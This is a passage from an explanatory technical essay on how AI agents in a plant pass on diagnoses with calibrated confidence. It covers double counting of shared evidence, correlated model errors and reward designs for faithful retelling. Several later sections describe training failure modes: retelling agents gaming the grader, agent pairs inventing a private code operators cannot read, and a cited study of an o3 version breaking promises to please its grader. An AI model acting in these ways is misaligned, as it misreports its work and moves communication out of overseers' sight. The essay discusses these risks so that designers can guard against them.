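| Same pump, inflated figure | 98% | 90% | €20,000 | €360 | No |
| Second pump, handheld meter | 70% | 7% | €20,000 | €400 | No; inspect the shaft |
| A large compressor | 95% | 50% | €200,000 | €5,000 | Yes |

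Confidence is higher in the compressor diagnosis than in the cooling-water pump diagnosis, so a check is less likely to find an error. It is still worth making because so much is at stake. A fixed rule such as "check everything below 80% confidence" would skip this check.

A check can also overturn a correct diagnosis. If the chance of that is $f$ and the resulting loss is $M$, the operator should subtract $p \times f \times M$ from the left side. With a 2% chance of a misleading normal reading, and €50,000 of damage if a worn bearing is then left running, this subtracts €700, and the handheld reading is still clearly worth taking.

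A more serious weakness is that the rule uses the sender's confidence to decide whether to check the sender, so an overconfident agent's claims go unchecked when they most need checking. To guard against this, a plant can also check a small random share of claims, whatever their stated confidence. Those checks may not be worth the effort that night, but they show whether the agent is right about 98% of the time when it states 98% confidence. If a claim arrives without a probability, the operator can use the share of similar log lines that have turned out to be right.

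### Claims that carry their own check

The sender's confidence hardly matters when anyone can check a claim almost completely and with little effort. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, produced with the AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

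Nobody had to read them or trust Alpöge. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release, on four grounds:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had run it.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
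4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

The proof is also a good test of the "always weak" rule. A language model generated much of it, but a proof checker is the sort of validated algorithm that Romanchuk and Bondar accept as a source of warrant. So a generated statement can become strongly warranted if something outside the model checks it.

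Only the first ground depends on human judgment. A machine can confirm that the code proves a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they intended. Torres also points out that the checks don't explain the proof, so a receiver can know that the result is true without knowing why.

An agent can't attach a proof that a bearing diagnosis is correct, and a signature would show only where the data came from. But software can check several of the accompanying statements almost as easily as it could check a proof or signature. It can recompute the average vibration, search the log for a hand reading, or confirm that a quoted passage appears in the maintenance history. It should run these checks before the operator sees the message, so that the operator can spend their limited time on the diagnosis itself.

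### Handoffs as a chance for fresh scrutiny

Information can get lost in a handoff, but a handoff can also be a chance to catch mistakes. This is one of several ways of thinking about its purpose that Patterson and Wears described in a 2010 paper on hospital handoffs. A doctor who has watched a patient all day may have stopped questioning the diagnosis, while the doctor taking over hasn't committed to it yet and may notice an error.

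The receiver needs access to the evidence to use that advantage. An operator who reads only "the pump has a bearing failure" can't reassess the diagnosis, while one who sees the vibration trend may notice that it jumped within a second, which suggests a cable fault more than gradual wear. For expensive decisions, a designer could give a reviewing agent the readings without the diagnosis and have it record its own explanation before comparing the two. Otherwise the reviewer may just find reasons to support the diagnosis it was given.

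A receiver who questions a claim can still pass it on faithfully by leaving the original unedited. If an operator doubts the bearing diagnosis and changes "70%" to "50%" in the record, the morning shift can't tell whose number it is. The operator should instead add a separate entry with the new figure and the reason for it, so that the next receiver gets both the claim and the objection.

### Review at high volume

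Checking a claim afresh takes time, and agents can produce claims much faster than people can examine them. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that review then becomes a ritual. They discuss programmers who approve code written by agents, but the argument applies to any approval that people give one decision at a time.

Authority, the formal right to make a decision, is different from capacity, the ability to reconstruct what the decision rests on and how it could go wrong in the time available. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision goes ahead and nobody has both authority and capacity. Suppose an operator needs ten minutes to understand an alarm, and so can handle six an hour. If the agents send forty an hour, the operator has ninety seconds for each. The operator can still approve all forty, and the log will look the same as if someone had understood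 every alarm.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that more automated checks might make this worse, because a hurried reviewer will read a row of green ticks instead of a vibration trend, which takes longer. For the pump, the ticks might be "record complete", "source signed" and "second model agrees", none of which shows whether the sensor works. The argument is plausible, but they offer no data for it, and it doesn't apply equally to every check. Ticks do harm when reviewers rely on them for a question they don't settle, whereas a proof checker settles the question a reviewer would otherwise have to answer, which frees up time.

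Romanchuk and Bondar also claim that beyond some volume, even partial verification becomes impossible. That assumes the reviewer divides their time evenly. An operator can instead properly examine the six alarms where checking has the largest expected net benefit and leave the rest. The decisions that matter most would still be verified, though no one would understand the other thirty-four.

They see three options, each with a drawback. The organisation can slow the agents to the reviewers' speed, make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions, or let the system act alone and accept liability for the results. The second seems the most practical for a plant. A shift supervisor could own the policy for low-stakes alarms, audit a random sample each week, and change the policy when the sample contains too many errors. The operator would then sign only for the six alarms they examined,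 and the other thirty-four would appear in the log as "not reviewed".

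## How to combine reports that may share a source

By 02:50, the shift log might contain entries about the cooling-water pump from two agents, each giving bearing wear a 70% chance. The combined probability is still 70% if both agents used the 01:55 vibration reading, but 98% if the second agent had separate evidence of equal strength, such as metal particles in the oil. By the earlier calculation, a hand reading is worth taking at 70% but not at 98%, so the operator can't choose an action from the confidence figures alone.

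### Counting one reading twice

Bayes' rule gives both answers. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

$$\frac{P(W \mid E)}{P(\text{not } W \mid E)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(\text{not } W)} \times \frac{P(E \mid W)}{P(E \mid \text{not } W)}$$

Here $W$ means that the bearing is worn, and $E$ is the evidence. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds before seeing the evidence. If one in ten such pumps has a worn bearing, the prior odds are 1:9. The second factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is with a worn bearing than without one. With a ratio of 21 for the high sensor reading, the odds become 21:9, or 7:3, which is a 70% probability that the bearing is worn.

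A receiver who treats the second agent's restatement as new evidence multiplies the odds by 21 again. But that agent would have restated the reading whether or not the bearing was worn, so the restatement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The operator's hand reading that night was normal, but a high one would have been new evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 5 in this example.

| Evidence | Odds of bearing wear | Probability |
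|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1:9 | 10% |
| Sensor reading | 7:3 | 70% |
| Sensor reading, and a restatement counted as new | 49:1 | 98% |
| Sensor reading, and a restatement recognised as one | 7:3 | 70% |
| Sensor reading, and a high hand reading | 35:3 | 92% |

The hand reading's ratio is only 5 after the sensor's because both instruments measure vibration rather than wear, so both read high on a pump that vibrates for some other reason. Suppose that of 1,000 such pumps, 100 have worn bearings, 7 vibrate for another reason and 893 run smoothly. Both instruments always detect real vibration, and each wrongly reads high on 4% of the smooth pumps. The sensor then reads high on 143 pumps, 100 of them with worn bearings. A hand reading rules out nearly all of the 36 false alarms on smooth pumps but none of the 7 pumps that vibrate for another reason, which leaves about 108 pumps, 100 of them with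 worn bearings. Used alone, the handheld meter would have had a ratio of 21, the same as the sensor's.

### Why the reports can't settle it

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no method can, in general, tell copies from independent confirmation from the reports alone. Identical reports can come from one piece of evidence or from several, and the right conclusion depends on which. Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information beyond the reports already received. The name comes from Sybil attacks on computer networks, in which one participant pretends to be many.

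In Bara's experiments, a language-model agent reported on invented documents, and a program combined the reports as if they were independent. The program's stated ranges contained the true value 94% of the time with one report on a single piece of evidence, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on that same piece. Spreading a fixed number of reports over 16 separate pieces of evidence removed the overconfidence.

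Receivers need the provenance of reports to tell whether they share a source. Bara found that a filter that merges similar-looking reports responded more to how the reports presented their evidence than to how many real sources they had. A change in presentation changed the number of groups the filter found by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources changed it by 0.04, which could be chance.

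### Data incest in sensor networks

Engineers who combine data from radars and robots have dealt with this problem for decades. They call it data incest or rumour propagation. *Managing data incest in a distributed sensor network* (McLaughlin, Krishnamurthy and Challa, 2003) describes it as using identical information several times as if it were independent.

A network needs only three links to count the same data twice. In *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the object-tracking software Stone Soup, a sensor sends its data to a central program and also to a second program, which merges them with another sensor's data and forwards the result to the central program. The central program counts the first sensor twice and reports too little uncertainty, which a naive observer could mistake for better performance. Removing the link from the first sensor to the second program solves the problem.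 A plant has the same three links if one agent reads both the vibration sensor and the diagnosing agent's log entry based on that sensor.

The problem is worse when reports travel in a loop. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) describes two programs that start with the same estimate and take turns sending each other their latest version. Each treats what it receives as new information. Although nobody has made a second measurement, the claimed variance (the expected squared error) falls to 1/2 of its original value after one exchange, then to 1/3, 1/5, 1/8 and 1/13, and approaches zero as the exchanges continue.

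When the receiver knows what two estimates share, it can remove the extra copy. Li gives the rule for variances, and the equivalent for odds is

$$O = \frac{O_1 \times O_2}{O_0},$$

where $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the two agents' odds and $O_0$ is the odds on the information they share. If both used the same reading, $O_0$ is 7:3, and the result is 7:3, or 70%. If they shared only the prior, $O_0$ is 1:9, and the result is 49:1, or 98%. Multiplying the agents' odds without dividing gives 84%, which is wrong in both cases.

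Agents can make this easier by sending only what they have added. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that robots exchange new information instead of full conclusions where possible. The diagnosing agent could write "this reading favours bearing wear by 21 to 1" next to its 70% estimate and include the reading's record number. The receiver would then apply the prior only once and could use the record number to spot a repeated reading.

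### Covariance intersection

Often nobody knows how much two estimates overlap. For this case, Julier and Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection in 1997. For a single quantity, with estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$ and variances $P_1$ and $P_2$, the method is

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{\omega}{P_1} + \frac{1-\omega}{P_2}, \qquad x = P\left(\frac{\omega\,x_1}{P_1} + \frac{(1-\omega)\,x_2}{P_2}\right).$$

The receiver chooses a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1, usually the one that makes $P$ smallest. The rule for independent estimates is the same but without the weights. Because the weights add to one, information that appears in both estimates counts only once. According to *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024), the resulting variance never understates the actual error, whatever the overlap, as long as the original variances don't either.

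Suppose two agents each estimate the pump's vibration at 7.9 mm/s with a variance of 1. The rule for independent estimates gives 7.9 with a variance of 0.5, which is too low if one agent copied the other. Covariance intersection gives 7.9 with a variance of 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (Graf, 2026) includes a similar example.

The method is too cautious when the estimates are independent. If they are also equally precise, the variance it gives is twice what it should be. In an example from Forsling and colleagues, with variances of 1 and 4, the method gives no weight to the second estimate, although an independent one would have reduced the variance to 0.8. For a single quantity, the combined variance is never lower than that of the more precise estimate. The method helps more when the estimates cover several quantities and each is precise about different ones.

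Li also describes split covariance intersection, a compromise for estimates known to be partly independent. If half of each agent's variance might be shared and the other half is independent, the combined variance is 0.75.

A receiver with two 70% figures of unknown origin can be just as cautious and stay at 70%. At the pump, if the reports were actually independent, the unnecessary hand reading costs €640 more on average than it saves, which is less than the €4,400 lost by wrongly trusting the 98%.

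### Models that make the same mistakes

Two agents can read different instruments and still make the same mistake because their models learned similar things. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

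Voting doesn't remove errors that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

A standard formula converts correlated reports into an equivalent number of independent ones:

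$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of reports and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.44 among six leading models that judged which of two answers was better, which makes the six equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. By the formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above $1/0.44$, or about 2.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result, with a panel of nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

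Using a second model from another company may not make the two reports more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones, but adding more independent judges did not always make the majority more accurate. In the fact-checking experiment in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen had the most similar errors of any two different models tested, even though they come from different families. A designer should therefore measure how often two agents are wrong together rather than rely on the models' names.

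Some published correlations overstate how much models' reports depend on each other. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. The paper defines error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that measure, two forecasters who correctly gave 50% for every coin toss would have a correlation of 1, because the same unpredictable outcomes are part of both forecasters' errors.

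If the agent that examined the oil had a correlation of 0.42 with the diagnosing agent, their two reports would be worth about 1.4 independent ones. Raising 21 to that power gives bearing wear a probability of about 89%, between the 70% for copies and the 98% for independent reports. This estimate is rough because the formula is exact only for normally distributed errors of equal size. The formula slightly overestimates the worth of the yes/no reports studied by Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, where three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 were worth 1.70 independent reports, compared with the formula's 1.88.

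Shao and colleagues also tested the popular remedy of telling the receiving model to count each source once. They gave four models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities without the instruction. With it, they used only one report per source, and their typical error rose to about 21 percentage points. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction helped when the reports were copies but increased error when they were independent. On this evidence, capable receivers benefit more from knowing how the reports are related than from a fixed rule, although a plant will rarely know the correlation as exactly as these models did.

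*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a wrong report more often when it matches an answer that was already plausible to them. A reviewing agent built on the same model as the diagnosing agent is therefore poorly suited to catching that agent's typical mistakes.

### Multiplying confidence along a chain

So far, the reports have all been about the same claim. In a chain, one claim depends on another, and a receiver may want to multiply the confidence at each stage. That is correct if each figure assumes that the earlier stages were right:

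$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

The sensor has a 75% chance of working. If it works, the probability of bearing wear is about 93%. Multiplying the two gives the earlier figure of 70%.

But the diagnosing agent's 70% already includes the doubt about the sensor. A receiver who multiplies it by 75% gets about 53% and has counted the same doubt twice. To prevent this, the sender should state the assumptions behind its figure, for example "93% if the sensor works".

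The product is also only the chance that every step holds, and a conclusion can be true even when a step fails. Suppose the planner thinks that if the bearing is worn, there is a 60% chance that poor lubrication caused it. The chance that poor lubrication wore out this bearing is then 42%. The six similar pumps might need more lubrication even if this bearing is sound, so 42% isn't the chance that they need it.

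Average accuracy rates need more care, because stages can fail on the same cases. If two agents are each right 90% of the time, multiplying those rates gives an 81% chance that both are right. The true figure is between 80% and 90%, so the error is small. The relative error can be much larger when a designer relies on the second agent to catch the first one's mistakes. Multiplying the two error rates gives a 1% chance that both are wrong, but the true figure could be as high as 10%. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.42, it is 4.8%.

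Xia and colleagues list the lack of formal rules for combining uncertainty across stages as one of the field's open problems. Probability theory already provides the rule, but agents seldom report the conditional probabilities needed to apply it.

### A procedure for several reports

A receiver with several reports on one claim can work through them like this:

1. Trace each report back to its observations, using the provenance record, and list every observation once. A second opinion on the same reading doesn't go on the list.
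2. Choose one prior, such as the share of similar pumps with worn bearings, and apply it once.
3. Multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each observation in turn. For each new one, ask how much it adds given what the earlier ones showed.
4. Reduce the weight of reports from agents that tend to be wrong together, using the mechanics' findings. If there is no record of their shared errors, treat agents built on the same model as one.
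5. If some of the overlap remains unknown, calculate the result twice, once as if the reports were copies and once as if they were independent. If both results lead to the same action, take it. Otherwise, find the source or make a new observation.
6. Record the combined probability together with the list of observations, so that the next receiver doesn't count them again.

Suppose the log contains the diagnosing agent's 70%, a second agent's 70%, the line "the pump has a bearing failure" and a note that another model agrees. All four are based on the 01:55 reading, so they count as one source and the probability stays at 70%. If the second agent's source were missing, the operator would get 70% by assuming a shared source and 98% by assuming independent sources. Those probabilities call for different actions, so the operator should fetch the handheld meter unless someone can quickly find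 out what the second agent read.

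## How to train agents to pass claims on faithfully

The operator has to guess what the second agent read because that agent's report doesn't mention it. A designer can ask agents for their sources and doubts in a prompt, require them in a form, or train agents to supply them. Training would have to cover three different skills:

- knowing how sure to be, so that the agent's private estimates are calibrated
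- saying so, by writing "70%" instead of "the bearing is worn"
- retelling someone else's doubt, even when the agent would have given a different figure itself

In the pump case, the diagnosing agent said how sure it was, but the summarising agent didn't pass this on faithfully. An agent can be good at judging claims and still retell them badly. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite scientific findings and asked what they believed about each one. A model's own belief hardly predicted whether its rewrite would sound more or less certain than the original. Better judgment alone would therefore probably not have preserved the 25% figure in the pump case.

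### Rewarding honest probabilities

Reinforcement learning is a common way to teach a model a skill that a program can score. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The standard score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. A lucky guess gets the same score as a well-founded answer, so this scoring does not discourage overconfidence.

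A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a penalty. It is "proper" if, on average, nobody can do better than to state the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score,

$$S(q,a) = (a-q)^2,$$

where $q$ is the stated probability and $a$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the claim is true with probability $p$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

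The sender can't change $p(1-p)$, which depends only on the claim. The other term is the cost of misreporting, and it is zero only when $q = p$. For a diagnosis that is right 70% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 98% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.29 |

Squaring the error means the agent gets the lowest average penalty by stating its confidence honestly. If the penalty were the plain distance between $a$ and $q$, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the agent would learn to claim certainty.

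Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the Brier penalty with the standard score:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

Both parts are necessary. With the penalty alone, an agent could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an honest answer with 70% confidence would be penalized 0.21 on average. With both parts, the deliberately wrong answer scores 0, and an honest answer with probability $p$ of being correct scores $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, or 0.49 at 70%. The agent does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the true probability.

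Some other proper rules would again reward deliberate mistakes. The logarithmic score subtracts $-\ln$ of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened. If it were combined with the standard score, an honest 50% answer would score $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$, so a deliberate mistake would score higher.

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer it, so the model often lacked the evidence. With the standard score, the model got 63.0% of the test questions right, and its confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. With the combined reward, it got 62.1% right, and its confidence was off by 3 points on average.

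The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the confidence of the model trained with the combined reward was still off by 21 points, compared with 46 with the standard score and 40 before training. An agent trained on pumps may therefore need retraining, or at least a new check, before it diagnoses compressors. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers. A diagnosing agent should therefore give all its alternatives at once, with weights that add up to 100%, and the reward should score the whole list.

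### Correcting the numbers without retraining the model

A plant that can't retrain its models can still train a small program to correct the probabilities they state. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind LProp, tested this in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* with pairs of agents solving a maze. Each agent saw half the map, and the two took turns sending short messages about the next move.

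Sending probabilities for every move worked no better than naming the preferred move for three of the four models, and only slightly better for the fourth. The researchers then trained a correction on 100 mazes with known solutions. After four rounds of messages, the correction at least doubled the share of mazes that each model solved using probabilities. Some of that gain was trivial, because the right move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule against going up or left worked about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly worse for GPT-5.

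The correction uses the previous agent's message as well as the current one, because agents tend to drift towards what they have just heard. Suppose a reviewing agent should say 40%, but it has just read the diagnosing agent's 70%. If it adds 10 points, half the distance between 50% and 70%, it says 50%. A program that has learned how strongly the first figure affects the second can recover the 40% from the 70% and the 50% together, but not from the 50% alone.

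A plant could train such a correction on its mechanics' findings. But the correction can't add information that the stated numbers lack, so it wouldn't help anyone rank alarms that all came with 70% confidence.

### What a calibration reward leaves out

A Brier reward depends only on the stated probability and the outcome. An agent that cites an invented sensor therefore gets the same reward as one that cites the real sensor, if both state the same probability.

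Training a summarising agent on outcomes can even teach it to misreport another agent's claims. Suppose the diagnosing agent reports 98% confidence that an alarm is real, but alarms of that kind are real 70% of the time. The summarising agent would learn to write "70%". That is the better estimate, but the diagnosing agent never gave it, and the morning shift can no longer discover that the diagnosing agent is overconfident. A reward for faithful retelling has to be based on how well the summary matches the message it summarises.

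### Training a speaker on what a listener concludes

An agent may estimate its confidence correctly and still write something that misleads the reader. One remedy is to fine-tune it on examples of good hedging. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) builds such examples by adding hedges to answers without changing what they assert. Two projects from 2024 instead trained models with a reward based on what the listener concluded.

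Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had a speaker model answer 10,000 trivia questions ten times each. A second model, the listener, accepted or rejected each answer according to how confident it sounded. The researchers blanked out the answer itself so that the listener couldn't rely on its own knowledge. They then trained the speaker to prefer the answers that had the best results:

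1. right and accepted, or wrong and rejected
2. right but rejected
3. wrong but accepted

In a small test, human listeners accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained speaker, compared with 32 from the untrained one. They accepted almost the same number of right answers, 30 from the trained speaker and 31 from the untrained one. Only five people took part, with fewer than 80 answers per speaker, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The training also made the speaker more cautious, and in a larger test with the simulated listener, it declined to answer 25% of the questions, up from less than 1%.

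The speaker learned to convey confidence partly through tone. For example, it added "Duh" after correctly dating the attack on Pearl Harbor to December. Tone works on a direct listener, but a summarising agent would probably remove it, so an agent in a chain should learn to state its confidence explicitly.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to write paragraphs that help a reader forecast the answer to a related question. The reader assigned a probability to each possible answer, and the model's reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right one. During training, a pair of small models stood in for the reader. When people read the paragraphs, their forecasts were better calibrated than those of people who read paragraphs from a model trained only to be accurate, and they got about as many answers right.

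This is the closest precedent for training agents to hand off claims, because the reward depends on what the reader ends up believing. But the writer expressed only its own doubts and never had to pass on anyone else's.

### Training a receiver whom to trust

Receivers need training too if they ignore a sender's track record. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave a model a question, other agents' answers to it, and those agents' answers to five earlier questions. The earlier questions came without the right answers, so the model had to judge which agents had been reliable.

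Rewarding only the final answer did not teach models to use this history. In an early experiment, a model saw answers from two other agents, one always right and one always wrong, and the researchers swapped the agents' roles at test time. A model that trusted the agent with the better record should have done much worse after the swap, but one small model's accuracy in mathematics fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% because it had learned to judge the current answers instead. When both agents were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7% because it tended to follow them.

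Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task into two steps. The model first sees only the history, writes a short profile of each agent and names the most reliable one. It then gets the profiles with the new question and answers. A separate reward for naming the right agent helped in the two-step version. Adding the same reward to the one-step version lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model learned to pick the agent from cues in the current answers.

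Working with four other agents, the small model Qwen 3-4B got 28 of 40 difficult science questions right with the two-step method and the naming reward, compared with 17 when trained without the history. On 90 questions from a broader set, it got 64 right compared with 61. Larger models often benefited from the two steps without any training.

Someone at the plant could give a reviewing agent the mechanics' findings on each diagnosing agent's past diagnoses before showing it the new ones. But the reviewing agent may then trust a good record too much. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the reliable and unreliable agents, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40%. A software update could similarly make a diagnosing agent unreliable after it had been right for years.

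### The missing work on retelling

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published work that trains an agent to preserve both the sources and the doubts in another agent's report. Belem and colleagues suggest training on faithful rewrites, or with a reward that penalises changes in certainty, but leave both for later research.

The closest published work addresses other parts of the problem. Shi and colleagues trained the small networks in LProp with a combination of the logarithmic and Brier scores, and left the language model unchanged. LProp doesn't pass on sources, and no agent restates anything in words. Some papers with "handoff" in the title are about transferring control. In *VH-GPO* (2026), for example, a teacher model takes over when a student model is stuck on a task, then lets the student finish.

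### A training set-up for retelling

Nobody has tested the set-up below, but most of its parts come from the experiments above. It uses invented cases whose support is known exactly, such as these:

| Planted case | Sender's probabilities | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, no hand reading | Wear 70%, sensor 25%, other 5% | Take a hand reading |
| Three instruments agree on the vibration | Wear 70%, misaligned shaft 28%, sensor 2% | Inspect the shaft |
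| High hand reading, and a mechanic heard grinding | Wear 97%, other 3% | Stop the pump |
| Two agents report wear, both from one sensor | Wear 70%, sensor 25%, other 5% | Take a hand reading |

A summary that says only "bearing wear" would lead a receiver to take the same action in all four cases, and that action would be wrong in at least one. The cases have to differ in how well they are supported, unlike the claims in Cao and Dou's test. Otherwise, the agent could succeed by giving every claim the same label.

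Each round of training would go like this:

1. The sender receives the evidence and writes a handoff record. The Brier score rewards it for calibration, as in the work by Damani and colleagues.
2. The retelling agent receives the record among unrelated log lines and writes a summary with a word limit.
3. The receiver sees only the summary. It states its probabilities and chooses an action.
4. The receiver then says which observations the claim rests on, who made the claim and whether anyone checked it.
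5. A program compares the receiver's answers with the sender's record and scores the retelling agent.

One possible reward for the retelling agent is

$$R = -C - \beta \sum_i (r_i - s_i)^2 - \gamma\, m.$$

Here $C$ is the average cost of the receiver's action, $s_i$ is the probability the sender gave to explanation $i$, $r_i$ is the probability the receiver took from the summary, and $m$ is the number of questions in step 4 that the receiver got wrong. The designer chooses $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which set how much each kind of error matters.

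In the pump example, suppose the receiver reads "the pump has a bearing failure" as 98% wear and 1% for each alternative. The sum of squares is then about 0.14, whereas a faithful summary would give zero. With the costs used earlier, stopping the pump at once costs €6,000 on average, while taking a hand reading first costs €1,600. The program should calculate these costs from the sender's probabilities, not from the outcome for one bearing. This removes luck from the score and prevents the retelling agent from scoring better by correcting an overconfident sender without saying so.

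The penalties for wrong decisions should also vary from round to round, and the retelling agent shouldn't see them. Otherwise, it could write "take a hand reading", omit the reasons and still get a good score for the decision. Suppose the penalty is $c$ for acting wrongly and $1-c$ for wrongly holding back, with $c$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The receiver's average penalty is then exactly half the Brier score of the probability it relied on, so the retelling agent can do well only by conveying the probability itself.

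Evidence from human handoffs supports basing an agent's reward on what the receiver understood. In the Geneva simulation, more experienced doctors did no better than less experienced ones, perhaps because doctors rarely find out what the next doctor understood.

### How the training can go wrong

The retelling agent could try to avoid penalties by making every claim sound doubtful. If it reported the 97% case as 70%, the receiver would take a hand reading first, and the average cost would be €1,060 instead of €600. The reward includes that loss, but the agent will learn to avoid it only if well-supported claims are common in the training set. LACIE ranks accepting a wrong answer below rejecting a right one, which may be part of why its speaker declined to answer so many questions.

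The word limit prevents agents from scoring perfectly on fidelity by copying the entire record. Receivers don't necessarily benefit from more text. When Shi and colleagues let each maze agent read the other's full response, including its reasoning, the pairs solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano could solve more than 85% of them when given the whole map. But the limit must leave enough room for the doubts, or the training will reward agents for dropping them.

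If the designer trains the retelling agent and the receiver together, they may develop a private code. For example, they could settle on "needs attention" for a probable sensor fault and "needs monitoring" for probable wear. The receiver would make excellent decisions from messages the night operator couldn't understand. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, mention that in some games GPT-6 Astra plans its moves in an algebraic shorthand it invented.

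Jiao and colleagues guarded against this by training a model with a weaker partner that stayed fixed. The two models wrote each solution to a mathematics problem together, and a coin flip decided which one wrote each word. When the trained model later took turns with the weaker one, step by step, it kept 99.8% of the score it achieved alone, compared with 94.3% for a model with ordinary training. The partner was a copy of the same model from before training, so the result doesn't show that people or other companies' models could follow the reasoning. For the pump, the receivers should be several fixed models from different developers, and operators should read a sample of the summaries.

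The models switched at word boundaries. If they had switched at the end of each sentence, the stronger one could have kept control by never ending its sentences. For the same reason, a retelling agent shouldn't be able to choose when it hands over or which claims count.

Training may also teach an agent to please the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested a late training version of OpenAI's o3 that had not had safety training. The model broke a promise in 87% of cases after learning from planted documents that its grader rewarded finishing the task, but in only 9% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. An agent that passes on claims might similarly learn to write "unverified" wherever the grader looks for it.

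A program should therefore check sources and statuses against the planted record wherever it can. A language model will still have to judge some of the wording. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) found that a judge calibrated with about a hundred labelled examples improved a model's mathematics as much as the answer key did. But the judge's calibration failed on problems that the model mostly got wrong, so a judge of summaries may also be least reliable on the hardest summaries.

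### When a prompt or a fixed format is enough

Prompting does little to improve calibration. When Damani and colleagues asked the model with standard training to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its average calibration error fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an average error of 9 points even without that analysis.

Instructing models to preserve certainty when they retell a claim has had mixed results. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the original certainty, the share of paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 51% to 40%. For rewrites in the style of a newspaper, it fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors raised certainty about as often as they lowered it, so the average certainty would show little change even though about two in five rewrites were wrong. The counts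 include slight changes, and a language model did the judging. A similar instruction clearly helped one of the models that Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested to keep limiting phrases. Naming the phrases that must be kept may help, but the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure.

Stronger models may need less help. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared agents that worked from their predecessors' notes with agents that kept their own memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 4.12 out of 5 with notes and 4.57 with memory. With notes, it lost 19% of the gain from memory, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna lost 48%. These scores measure task success, which an agent can achieve without knowing its sources, but they are a good reason to test the current model before paying to train it.

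| What has to survive | Usually enough | When training is worth considering |
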